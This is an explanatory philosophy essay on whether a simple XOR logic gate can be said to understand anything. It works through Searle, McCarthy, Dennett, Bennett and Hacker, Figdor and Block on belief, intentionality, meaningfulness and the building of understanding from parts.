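# Can an XOR circuit understand anything? Simple logic circuits as test cases for the word "understand"

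## What is an XOR circuit, and why ask whether it understands anything?

An XOR circuit, or exclusive-or gate, is one of the simplest parts of a digital computer. It has two inputs and one output, each of which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they are the same. Almost nobody thinks it understands anything, so philosophers and computer scientists use it, along with thermostats, adding machines and calculators, to test accounts of understanding. An account that implies the gate understands something seems too broad, but anyone who excludes the gate needs to explain what a larger machine, or a person, has that it lacks.

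The example does not come from a single text. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued from thermostats and adding machines. Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, used an XOR gate to explain how a computer adds. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Giulio Tononi and Me*, argued about whether a grid of XOR gates is conscious. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, gave a single gate a score for intelligence. These examples are at most loosely related, so a conclusion about one does not automatically apply to the others.

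### What the gate does

A truth table lists a gate's output for every possible pair of inputs. This one gives XOR, with two other common gates for comparison:

| First input | Second input | XOR | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The Dive into Systems textbook chapter *Logic Gates* explains that a gate is made of transistors, which act as switches in a piece of silicon, and that engineers read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. In an XOR gate, the voltages on two input wires switch some transistors on and others off, so that the output voltage is high only if exactly one input voltage is high. An engineer without an XOR gate can combine simpler gates so that the output is 1 when (A OR B) is 1 and (A AND B) is 0.

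An XOR circuit doesn't have to be made of silicon. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end is one, because if the switch positions are labelled suitably, the lamp is on exactly when the two labels differ. But a device must fit the whole XOR table, including the rows that never come up in practice. Block requires this of anything that computes. A device that happens to produce a 1 after a 1 and a 0 is not an XOR gate unless it would have produced a 0 had both inputs been 0. Which voltage to call 1, however, is a convention, and this makes it hard to say exactly what the gate would understand.

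### Why XOR and not some other gate

If all four input pairs are equally likely, an observer who sees only one input to an XOR circuit learns nothing about the output. We can show this exactly by measuring uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

The output of AND is 1 in one case out of four, which amounts to 0.811 bits of uncertainty. If one input is 0, the output must be 0, so no uncertainty remains. If that input is 1, the output depends entirely on the other input, so 1 bit remains. These two cases are equally likely, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, and knowing one input supplies 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. The output of XOR is equally likely to be 0 or 1, which amounts to 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing one input leaves those odds unchanged, so it supplies 0 bits. Only the two inputs together supply the full bit. Bohm, Ragusa and colleagues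 (2025) give these figures in *Functional Information Decomposition* and call XOR "pure synergy". *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses XOR as the canonical example of information that is in a combination of inputs but in neither input alone. Of the sixteen possible functions of two bits, only XOR and its opposite, XNOR, have an output that varies while each input alone gives no information about it.

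This matters because a sceptic can dismiss most trivial devices as merely passing a signal along. A wire does that, and an AND gate comes close, since a single 0 determines its output. An XOR gate's output depends on a relation between its two inputs, and grasping relations is a good part of what people usually mean by understanding. If understanding is defined as combining information, it is hard to see how to exclude XOR.

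XOR is also used in binary addition. The four one-digit sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 0 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 10, and the right-hand digit of each answer is the XOR of the two digits being added. An AND gate produces the carried 1 in the last sum, and the two gates together are called a half adder. Teachers say that a child does or doesn't understand addition, so people are tempted to use the same word for a component that adds.

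It is also easy to describe XOR in mental terms, for example by saying that it "notices a difference". Even Block, a careful philosopher, calls the gate a "difference detector" and writes, without scare quotes, that it "sees different things" when its inputs are 1 and 0. A few pages later in the same chapter, he does use scare quotes when he writes that the simplest processors "know" only the forms of the symbols they handle. Searle's explanation is that tools are extensions of human purposes, so people find it natural to describe them in the terms they use for themselves. Finding a description natural is no evidence that it is literally true. But because XOR is so easy to describe this way, it is a good case for checking what, if anything, a mental word adds to the truth table.

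### Four questions that run together

Whether the gate understands is a separate question from whether it is intelligent, whether its states are about anything, and whether it has any experience. Answering any one of these questions does not by itself answer the others.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean a capacity for activities such as working out a sum, making up one's mind about graduate school or discovering how people make spaghetti. Choi measures intelligence with "intelligence density", the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description in bits. An XOR gate has two possible outputs and about four bits of structure, so its density is log₂(2) / 4 = 0.25. AND and OR gates get the same score. Choi classes all three as "computation without knowing" and treats consciousness as a separate question.

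Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", which has no special connection with intending to do something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987) explain in *Intentionality* that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. Block argues that aboutness and intelligence can each exist without the other. Words on a page are about things but have no intelligence. Block also imagines that particles in a swamp come together by chance as a perfect duplicate of your brain. Connected to suitable inputs and outputs, the duplicate could do arithmetic, so it is arguably intelligent. But no information about Bernini or the Pantheon has ever reached it, so Block concludes that it cannot be thinking about them, even when it goes through the same process as a brain that is.

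Aboutness can be divided further into derived and original intentionality. A symbol has derived intentionality when people give it its meaning; we could decide tomorrow that the name "McCarthy" stands for Minsky. Original intentionality is meaning that a state has for the system itself, and nobody's decision can change it. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, applies this distinction to the XOR gate. An observer can interpret its switches as doing logic or addition, but the switches have no meaning for the system. Similarly, the word "End" on a washing machine means something to the person waiting for the laundry but nothing to the machine. Both sides can therefore agree that a 1 on the output wire means "different", but they disagree about whether it could mean that to anything besides the people who use the gate.

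A thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing. In *The Conscious Mind*, David Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that a thermostat has an unarticulated "flash" of experience, but in the same passage he denies that it is at all intelligent and does not claim that it can think. A reader who finds the flash incredible can still accept the distinction between being conscious and being intelligent or able to think.

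Understanding is the hardest of the four to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls the concept "protean". Understanding seems to require more than correct output, since a pupil can recite a correct answer without understanding it. Philosophers dispute how much more it requires and how far it depends on the other three. Searle ties understanding to aboutness. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese answers written Chinese questions by following rules for matching characters. Searle argues that the man has everything a program could give him but understands none of the Chinese, because he does not know what the characters mean. A philosopher who sees understanding as a kind of competence will ask why it must involve meaning. On either view, even if the gate is not conscious, concluding that it does not understand requires a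 further premise connecting consciousness to understanding.

### Understanding what?

The meaning of "understand" also depends on what is being understood. Because of Searle, the literature mostly discusses understanding a language, which clearly comes in degrees. Searle reports that he understands English well, French less well, German even less, and Chinese not at all.

Understanding a subject is different. Philosophers call it objectual understanding, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives politics and the presidency as examples. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, a person understands a subject through a theory she has committed herself to. How well she understands it depends on how far she can use the theory, how well it fits the facts and how good her reasons for it are.

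People also speak of understanding an instruction. Searle mentions the automatic door that "understands instructions" from its photoelectric cell, and holds that this is not at all the sense in which a person understands English. Müller explains the difference with Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and acting in accordance with a rule, which only requires doing what the rule would require. A vending machine acts in accordance with a rule when it takes coins and delivers a can.

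The things an XOR gate might understand that are worth discussing are a very small subject, such as one-digit addition, and an instruction, such as "output 1 if the inputs differ". Nobody claims that it understands a language. Even the instruction is a stretch, because the gate is never given one. Unlike a programmable computer, which takes in a program from outside, the gate has its rule built into its wiring.

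### Three arguments

Trivial circuits appear in three arguments about understanding, which have different conclusions and can fail in different places. One is the counterexample:

1. Account A implies that an XOR gate understands something.
2. An XOR gate understands nothing.
3. Therefore account A is false.

A might be "to understand a function is to give its correct value for every input". The gate does that for all four input pairs, so by that definition it would understand XOR. Searle states the pattern most clearly, though he writes about belief. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle answered that the study of mind starts from facts like these: humans have beliefs, and thermostats and adding machines do not. He concluded that any theory which denies this is false.

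The argument is valid, and one can usually check premise 1 against the wording of the account, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. A defender of A can keep the account, reject premise 2 and conclude that the gate does understand something, however little. Chalmers makes a similar move for consciousness when he writes that someone who finds a conscious thermostat crazy "at least owes us an account of just why it is crazy". The conclusion is also narrow, because it rules out one account of understanding without establishing which machines, if any, do understand.

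The argument from parts aims at the machines themselves:

1. No single gate understands anything.
2. A computer consists of nothing but gates and the connections between them.
3. If none of a thing's parts understands anything, the whole does not understand anything.
4. Therefore no computer understands anything.

The argument depends on premise 3, the step from parts to whole. The closest published version of this step is probably Searle's example of a man who operates an elaborate set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and Searle finds it absurd that the two together should. Searle also argues that the man could memorise the entire system and run it in his head, which would leave no larger whole to do the understanding. Block, writing about intelligence, describes a research method based on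 the opposite of premise 3. Cognitive scientists explain an intelligent capacity by breaking it down into less intelligent ones, until they reach parts that are wholly mechanical. Whether understanding can be broken down in the same way is a separate question.

The series starts from the same gate and builds up slowly:

1. A single XOR gate understands nothing.
2. If a system understands nothing, adding one more gate to it will not produce a system that understands something.
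3. One can get from a single XOR gate to a large computer by adding one gate at a time.
4. Therefore a large computer understands nothing.

Someone who is sure that the computer at the end of the series understands can reverse the argument and conclude that either some particular gate made the difference or the first gate already understood a little. People often just ask "so where does understanding begin?", a question that relies on premise 2. Chalmers gives a version of the argument for consciousness and finds it odd that a system with n elements should lack experience while one with n + 1 has it. He also argues that we can't treat consciousness like baldness, where no single hair marks the boundary because the word is vague. He finds it much less plausible that there could be no fact about whether a system is conscious.

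Understanding may resemble baldness, which comes in degrees, more than consciousness does. Searle's example of understanding French better than German suggests this, and *Explicating objectual understanding* combines degrees of understanding with a threshold above which one may simply say that somebody understands. Anyone who defends such a threshold still has to explain what the extra gates contribute, and pointing to their number is not enough. Chalmers argues in the *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* that life requires complexity because adaptation and reproduction require it, and that anyone who appeals to complexity to explain the mind must likewise name a function that the complexity makes possible.

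All three arguments start from the premise that an XOR gate understands nothing. Searle says he is asserting "without argument" that thermostats and adding machines have no beliefs. On whether adding machines understand, he says only that they "are not in that line of business".

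## Is it false, meaningless or merely pointless to say that a gate understands?

People reject the sentence "the XOR gate understands difference" for different reasons. Searle's remarks on adding machines imply that it is false. John McCarthy's work on thermostats suggests a milder objection, that anyone who knows the truth table learns nothing from the sentence. Philosophers who follow Ludwig Wittgenstein would say that it is neither true nor false, because nothing would count as a gate understanding something. The reason matters because all three arguments about trivial circuits work only if it is true that a gate understands nothing. If the sentence is merely pointless, it might still be true, and if it is meaningless, its denial is presumably meaningless too.

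### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) distinguished whether a mental description of a machine is legitimate from whether it is useful. He considered a description legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. He used a thermostat to argue that a description can be legitimate but of little use.

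The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy gives it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He gives it no other beliefs, not even about whether the heat is on. Searle later told an anecdote about the three beliefs, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), and called the claim his favourite in "the literature of exaggerated claims" for computers. McCarthy is more guarded in the paper, where he grants that nobody needs beliefs to understand a thermostat and says he defends ascribing them "partly as a provocation" to people who think such talk is sloppy.

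He does claim some benefit. Thermostats measure temperature in different ways, and one set of beliefs describes them all. Belief talk can also help with repairs. When McCarthy's house was too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. (Neither did. A valve was stuck.)

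McCarthy says the thermostat believes that the room is too cold, but he sees "no need to say that it understands the concept". The words "too cold" and their grammar belong to our language, and the thermostat has no such language. In a short entry on understanding, he suggests that it involves knowing a collection of facts, including general laws from which one can deduce answers to questions. An XOR gate has no such knowledge. Its truth table is symmetrical, so its behaviour fits the law that if A differs from B then B differs from A, but it can't deduce anything from that law. McCarthy similarly distinguishes believing a law of logic from merely using it. He says many problem-solving programs of his day could use such a law but could not reason about their own ability to use it.

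So even a writer who attributes beliefs to thermostats offers no support for the claim that "the gate understands difference". His approach supports, at most, the claim that "the gate believes that its inputs differ".

### What would belief add to the truth table?

An XOR gate does surprisingly well on McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription of beliefs. Suppose we count an output of 1 as the belief that the inputs differ and an output of 0 as the belief that they are the same, and the gate's goal is to report differences. The beliefs are consistent, they come from something like observation, and the gate acts on them as its goal requires. McCarthy also prefers to ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour, which excludes stones, because they do nothing, but doesn't exclude the gate. The gate does worse on the criterion that beliefs shouldn't change too rapidly, because it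 swaps its only belief for the opposite one whenever a single input changes.

Ascribing beliefs to the gate would not be useful. McCarthy gives several reasons for ascribing beliefs to a program even when we have its complete listing. We often can't observe the program's current state, and simulating it may take far too long. We may want general conclusions that no finite number of simulations would supply. The beliefs may also be easier to follow than the listing. None of these reasons applies to XOR. An engineer can measure the voltages on the wires and simulate the gate by looking up a row in its truth table, and four simulations cover every case. "The output is 1 if the inputs differ" is already as simple as any sentence about what the gate believes.

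Talking about beliefs doesn't help when the gate is faulty either. Suppose the first input is stuck at 0. The gate copies its second input, so its output is wrong in the two rows of the truth table where the first input should be 1. The description "the first input is stuck at 0" predicts both errors and identifies the wire an engineer should check. Saying that the gate falsely believes its first input is 0 predicts the same errors but doesn't identify the wire.

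The philosopher Daniel Dennett made prediction the whole basis for using mental words. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we work from its material and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and want given its purpose, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. The intentional stance is worth taking when it predicts well and the other two are too laborious. It works on a chess program, because someone who assumes that the program wants to win can often guess its next move without reading the code.

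We can apply the same method to the gate. If the inputs are 1 and 0, the gate ought to believe that they differ, and it wants to report differences, so we predict that it will output 1. That prediction is correct, and so are the predictions for the other three rows of the truth table. But we knew that the gate wants to report differences only because we had read that table. If we had said that it wants to report matches, the same reasoning would have predicted the outputs of an XNOR gate. The design stance had already given us the predictions, and we then redescribed the result as a desire.

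Mental words become useful when people have no short description of another kind. Even an enormous machine can have such a description, so the gate's small size does not explain why mental words are pointless for it. Parity, for example, extends XOR to many inputs and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. A parity circuit with 300 inputs has a truth table of 2³⁰⁰ rows, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same short rule is still enough to work out every row. McCarthy makes the related observation, in a note to his paper, that cars are more complex than thermostats but it is harder to ascribe beliefs to them.

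McCarthy (1983) later said more plainly that describing a machine in human terms is a good idea when it conveys something "that cannot as conveniently be said some other way". By that standard, talking about a gate's beliefs is pointless, but the standard doesn't settle whether it is also false.

### Is the mind in the eye of the beholder?

Searle thought McCarthy's standard was too permissive. If a thermostat, a "hunk of metal on the wall", has beliefs, he argued, then so do the telephone, the tape recorder and the light switch, and "the mind is everywhere". He thought a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, which a theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats fails to do.

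McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he had never meant that telephones, light switches and calculators believe things. Two light switches on a staircase can make an XOR circuit, so this presumably rules out the gate too. He included thermostats to keep the theory tidy, and compared them to 0 and 1 in the number system. Nobody needs numbers to deal with an empty set or a set with one member, but a number system should still include 0 and 1. McCarthy (1979), in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, had already complained that Dennett demanded too much of a believer, and compared this to starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense.

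This answers part of Searle's complaint. A theory of belief could include thermostats and still distinguish them from people, just as arithmetic includes 1 and still distinguishes it from a million. McCarthy also ascribes mental qualities one at a time, without first asking whether a machine has a mind, so he can say that a thermostat has a belief but no beliefs about its own beliefs, no ability to reason and no understanding.

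But Searle also doubted that the thermostat's states are beliefs in the sense that people's are, and McCarthy's own test of legitimacy supports that doubt. If you hear that Anna believes her room is too cold, you can guess that she may put on a jumper, shut the window or complain to the landlord. If you hear that the thermostat believes the room is too cold, you learn that it will send a signal to the furnace. These two ascriptions don't seem to express the same information. The case for the gate is even weaker, since from "the gate believes that its inputs differ" you learn only that its output is 1. Searle's own requirements may be too strict, though. He asks for beliefs that could be strong or weak, anxious or secure, rational or superstitious, yet he credits dogs with mental states, and it is doubtful that dogs have superstitions.

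Searle's other objection is that the difference between mental and nonmental systems must be intrinsic to the systems, since otherwise anyone could treat people as nonmental and hurricanes as mental. McCarthy seems to invite this objection in his reply, where he says that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a system only when someone's knowledge of it is best expressed that way, and that thermostats are "sometimes" such systems. His example is telling a child that a candle held under the thermostat will "fool it into thinking the room is too hot". The child finds this helpful, while a repairer would rather think about the parts. If having beliefs meant only that somebody finds it useful to ascribe them, the same thermostat would have beliefs for the child and none for the repairer.

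McCarthy can avoid this result by keeping his original distinction between usefulness and legitimacy. The usefulness of an ascription depends on who is asking and what they already know, while its legitimacy depends on how well it fits the machine's states and behaviour, which is the same for everyone. Searle's hurricane objection is also weaker than it seems. Anyone can choose to treat a hurricane as an agent that wants to reach Florida, but that choice doesn't affect whether the resulting forecasts are accurate.

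McCarthy says that all his reasons for ascribing beliefs are "epistemological", meaning that they come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. A being without those limits could predict people from physics alone, without using the word "belief", but it wouldn't follow that people have no beliefs. Likewise, we can't conclude that an XOR gate has no beliefs just because we don't need them to predict what it does.

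### From pointless to false

Searle denied "without argument" that adding machines have beliefs, but elsewhere in the same paper he provides material for an argument. He says that we find it natural to credit apes and dogs with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and can see that they are made of stuff similar to our own. Neither reason applies to an XOR gate. Searle also says that if a robot behaved just like a person, but we knew how to account for its behaviour without assuming that it had a mind, we would not attribute one to it. We can account for an XOR gate's behaviour in that way about as completely as we can account for anything.

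This is a good reason not to say that the gate understands, but it doesn't prove in general that such claims are false. Suppose neuroscientists one day account for every movement of a person's body by describing only neurons. If explaining a thing without mental words showed that it had no mind, we would have to conclude that people understand nothing. Searle would reject that conclusion, because he treats the existence of human mental states as a starting fact for the study of mind. So he needs a weaker rule, such as "assume that a thing has no understanding unless there is some reason to think it has". That rule is sensible and covers the gate, but it makes "an XOR gate understands nothing" a well-supported default rather than the starting fact Searle took it to be.

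For Searle, the gate has no understanding at all. He accepts that he only partly understands German, but says that the computer's understanding "is zero". Someone who thinks that understanding comes in degrees could still ask why the gate has none rather than a very small amount. Searle would presumably answer that he knows what some German words mean, while the gate doesn't know what anything means.

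### Could the sentence be nonsense?

Wittgenstein suggested a different reason for rejecting such sentences. In section 281 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, which *Do Brains Think?* quotes, he says that we can ascribe sensation, sight or blindness only to a human being and "what resembles (behaves like) a living human being". In section 360 he denies that "a machine surely cannot think" is an empirical statement, something learned by examining machines. His reason is that we say only of human beings and what is like them that they think.

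The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker based a long criticism of brain science on section 281. Their *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006) starts from the principle that a sentence must make sense before it can be true. They argue that it makes no sense to ascribe thought to an oyster, because there is no such thing as an oyster behaving thoughtfully. They would therefore see no point in an experiment to find out whether oysters think.

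Bennett and Hacker's best-known charge is the "mereological fallacy", which is to apply to a part a word that makes sense only when applied to the whole (mereology is the study of parts and wholes). They think a person's brain doesn't think, just as an aeroplane's engines don't fly. If a few neurons in your brain happened to compute XOR, it would be a mereological fallacy to say that those neurons understand difference, because you are the one who understands it. The charge doesn't apply to an XOR gate in a laptop, because Bennett and Hacker don't think that the laptop understands anything either. They explicitly say that ascribing psychological properties to a computer is mistaken without being a mereological fallacy.

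They go further than most people would and say that when someone uses a slide rule, nobody and nothing literally calculates the result. In their view, to calculate, one must grasp a wide range of concepts, know the rules and understand the operations. It seems to follow that a half adder doesn't literally add, let alone understand addition.

Bennett and Hacker hold that only an animal to which conscious behaviour can intelligibly be ascribed can be called conscious "either truly or falsely". If they are right, and the same goes for understanding, then it is not true that the gate lacks understanding, any more than it is true that the number seven is unmarried. The counterexample argument would then need a premise other than "an XOR gate understands nothing". We could argue instead that an account of understanding is defective if it treats "the gate understands XOR" as a meaningful sentence.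 But that premise is about the rules for using a word, so a defender of the account can ask whether those rules are fixed.

One might object that we plainly understand the sentence. McCarthy and Searle argued about thermostats for years, and neither seems to have been confused about what the other meant. Bennett and Hacker could reply that people can argue about a sentence because it resembles others that make sense. We know what it is for a child to understand difference, and we imagine something similar happening inside the gate. That may well explain how people can argue about the sentence, but it doesn't prove that the sentence is nonsense, because we would imagine the same thing if it made sense and was obviously false.

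Dennett took a middle position. He suggested that part of a brain can "sort of believe" that there is an open door ahead, just as a small child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor. One might similarly say that the gate sort of understands difference. Bennett and Hacker reply that the child shows some of the normal signs of believing when she says "Daddy is a doctor" and points to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. A part of a brain can't assert anything, answer or point, so they say it sort of believes only in the sense in which it is "sort of" an ocean, because there are brain waves.

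The joke works less well against a gate than against a lump of brain tissue. A child who presses a button whenever two cards differ shows one of the normal signs of grasping difference, and an XOR gate with suitable sensors could press the button in all the same cases. The gate would then resemble the child in relevant behaviour, which a wrinkled grey surface does not. Bennett and Hacker can still point out that pressing the button counts as a sign of understanding because of other things the child can do and the gate can't, such as picking out the odd card in a row of ten, noticing that she has made a mistake, and saying how the cards differ.

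In his comments on Dennett, McCarthy thinks of concepts such as belief as having a meaning only within rough, everyday theories, like the theory of skiing that two instructors share. One instructor says that a pupil fell because he didn't bend his knees, and the other blames his weight distribution. They can settle the matter by watching a film of the fall, because they agree about how skiing works. If we push such a concept beyond the cases for which people developed it, McCarthy says, we are "forced to improvise", because common usage doesn't settle the answer. Applied to the gate, this means that "understands" makes sense in a classroom but has no settled application to a device that can't forget, guess or explain itself. We could choose whether to extend the word to the gate. Wittgenstein's followers would call the extension nonsense, while McCarthy would only warn us against treating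 our choice as a discovery about the gate.

### What happens when the use of a word changes?

Arguments from ordinary use are vulnerable because use changes. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that it is changing now. Her blog post about the book, *1. The Problem*, lists claims from the peer-reviewed literature that fruit flies and plants make decisions, neurons have preferences and bacteria converse. According to the review of *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she considers four ways to read such claims. They could be nonsense, as Bennett and Hacker hold, or metaphor, or they could use the old words in a new technical sense. Figdor defends the fourth reading, that scientists mean the words literally and refer to the same capacity in a neuron as in a person. She compares this with the periodic table, which gave chemists objective criteria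 for what counts as a given substance and so changed what people meant by the names of familiar substances.

Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, rejects the idea that neurons decide only in a watered-down sense. She argues that anyone who says nonhuman creatures have only "attenuated" versions of human capacities is assuming that the human version is the standard for all the others. A mantis shrimp sees in its own way, and nobody concludes that it only sort of sees. She also points out that the intentional stance can't justify treating human and nonhuman cases differently, because it interprets mental words the same way in both.

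Figdor says in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the new claims can be true or false, but her view doesn't imply that they are true. She allows that humans might turn out to be the only creatures with psychological properties. For now she limits her view to living things, though she says this limit is empirical and advances in artificial intelligence may remove it. If we extended her view to logic gates, "the gate understands difference" would be meaningful and literal, but it could still be false.

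There is also a good reason not to extend it that far yet, which is that Figdor's examples depend on evidence. Scientists describe fruit flies as deciding partly because the flies' behaviour fits the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists developed to explain human choices. In that model, noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers a choice. Scientists had to discover that the model fits flies, and it might not have. No comparable model of human understanding exists to test on an XOR gate. The truth table fits both the gate and a person who sorts pairs of cards without error, but it gives only the right answers, not how the person reaches them. Figdor also accepts that some psychological words may never get a scientific definition, just as orichalcum, a metal in ancient texts, never got a place in the periodic table, and "understand" may be one of those words.

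Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises her argument for overlooking the possibility that a word might refer to a capacity in another species that differs from the human one without being a lesser version of it. This suggests a more charitable way to talk about gates. One could say that an XOR gate "detects" differences in a sense of its own, which engineers can define exactly, without claiming that this is a first small step towards human understanding.

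Bennett and Hacker also say that nothing in their argument stops scientists from introducing new concepts. They say we could even adopt a convention of calling a brain conscious whenever its owner is, but they doubt that anyone would gain by it. Their example of a bad extension is the linguist Noam Chomsky's word "cognize", for how people supposedly know universal grammar. People who cognize something can't say what it is, don't recognise it when told, never learnt it and can't forget it. "Apart from that," Bennett and Hacker remark, "cognizing is just like knowing!" A gate's "understanding" of difference would be similarly unlike ordinary understanding, because the gate can't explain what it understands, apply it to anything besides two voltages, or misunderstand it.

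In *The Nonsense View*, a chapter of her book, Figdor argues that their criticism of neuroscientists fails by their own standards. Whether or not she is right, the XOR gate is a poor case for her side, because nothing has happened that would justify a new use of "understand". Biologists learned surprising things about plants and bacteria, but nobody has learned anything surprising about which inputs make an XOR gate output 1. If people started saying that gates understand, the sentence might become true in a new sense of the word, but we would still want to know whether gates understand in the old sense.

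### How loose usage slips in

People can also easily stretch a word without having discovered or decided anything. Block does this when he says that the XOR gate "sees different things" and continues "and so outputs a '1'". His explanation of the adder would work just as well with "the inputs are 1 and 0, so the output is 1", but it would no longer suggest that the gate had a reason. A person who sees that two things differ can say so because she has seen it, and "sees ... and so" describes wiring in the same way. Block is teaching binary addition, and no reader will be misled about that. It would be a problem if someone later cited the gate's "seeing" as evidence that it has the beginnings of a mind.

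The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about a worse version of this habit among his colleagues. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he argued that researchers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He says that someone who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in an essay by the researcher Melanie Mitchell, cited in *Wishful Mnemonics*, 2023). He recommends calling the loop G0034 and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 carries out some part of understanding.

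Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes another of McDermott's examples. A program has a link from a node labelled HAPPINESS to a node labelled STATE-OF-MIND, recording that the first is an instance of the second. This looks like a small piece of knowledge about happiness. If we rename the second node G1073, the program works exactly as before, but the link now records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott says "looks much more dubious".

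Renaming can't show that a program doesn't understand. If you called your neighbour G0034, she would still understand English. Renaming only removes any support the claim got from the name, so the claim has to rest on what the thing does. We can still easily tell that your neighbour understands English, because she can answer questions, follow directions and tell you when you have misunderstood her. If we rename a "difference detector" G0034, we can still establish that it computes XOR by trying all four pairs of inputs, but no further test would show that it understands difference.

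## Can something that understands be built from gates that do not?

According to the argument from parts, a computer understands nothing because it consists of gates and no gate understands anything. Block describes a method that explains an intelligent ability by breaking it down into less intelligent ones, and this method depends on much the same facts.

### From gates to multiplication

Philosophers call an imaginary little man inside the head a homunculus. Saying that a homunculus in a woman's head recognises words does not explain how she recognises them, because we would then have to explain the homunculus. Block's method is to replace him with several stupider ones. He sketches a word-recogniser that might have one part to fetch each incoming word, another to compare it with dictionary entries until it finds a match, and a third to retrieve what the dictionary records about the word's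 grammar and meaning. No part recognises words by itself, and a machine can easily fetch and match.

With arithmetic we can follow the division all the way down. In a half adder, the XOR gate supplies the right-hand digit of the answer and the AND gate supplies the left-hand digit:

| Sum | AND gate | XOR gate | Answer in binary | Answer in decimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 | 00 | 0 |
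| 0 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 1 + 0 | 0 | 1 | 01 | 1 |
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

A half adder can only add two one-digit binary numbers. With longer numbers, each column after the first must also add the digit carried from the column to its right, which takes two half adders and an OR gate. For example, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11 in binary. The right-hand column gives 1 + 1 = 10, so its digit is 0 and it carries 1. In the next column, the first half adder gives 1 + 1 = 10, and the second adds the carried 1 to that 0, which makes 1. The OR gate outputs a carry if either half adder produced one, as the first did here, so the answer is 110, or 6.

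Block then gets multiplication out of addition. His program uses three registers, which are places to store a number. M and N hold the numbers we want to multiply, and A will hold the answer. The program puts 0 in A and checks whether N holds 0. If it does, the program stops. If not, it subtracts 1 from N, adds the number in M to A, and checks N again. For 3 × 2, M holds 3 throughout:

| Step | N | A |
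|---|---|---|
| Put 0 in A | 2 | 0 |
| N is not 0, so subtract 1 from N and add 3 to A | 1 | 3 |
| N is not 0, so subtract 1 from N and add 3 to A | 0 | 6 |
| N is 0, so stop | 0 | 6 |

Each step of the program sets a register to 0, checks for 0, subtracts 1 or adds. None of these steps is a multiplication, and circuits made of gates can do all of them.

### Where the explanation stops

Block calls a part a primitive processor when cognitive science has to say what it does but not how it does it. A cognitive scientist can explain how the multiplier works by describing its program, but explaining how the XOR gate works requires describing transistors, which is a job for electronics. Which parts are primitive depends on how the machine is built. Block points out that each gate in an adder could be a whole computer, or even a person. Those gates would not be primitive, because we could explain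 how the computers work by describing their programs.

Block also says that primitive processors are the only computing devices of which behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, is true. He thinks it is false of minds, and computers show why. Suppose one multiplier works in decimal throughout, while another converts its inputs to binary, multiplies them and converts the answer back. They always give the same answers but compute them differently. Two XOR gates can't differ in this way, because gates with the same truth table count as the same computing device, whatever they are made of. So if understanding depends on how a thing works out its answers, a gate has nothing for it to depend on, because it has no program.

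Block compares two AND gates to show how little the material matters. In the electrical one, closing both input switches sends current through an electromagnet, which pulls a third switch closed. The other uses a cat on a leash and three mice, with a fed mouse counting as 1 and a hungry mouse as 0. The cat pulls hard enough to lift a door only when it sees that both input mice have got out to their cheese. The open door lets the third mouse reach some cheese too. The two devices have the same truth table, so a computer could use either.

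### Why the gate had better understand nothing

Suppose we explained a woman's understanding of difference by finding an XOR gate in her brain that understands difference. The explanation would be circular, because we would still have to explain how the gate understands it. If the gate understood a little less than she does, we would have made some progress, but we would have to keep dividing it into simpler parts until we reached parts that work without understanding anything.

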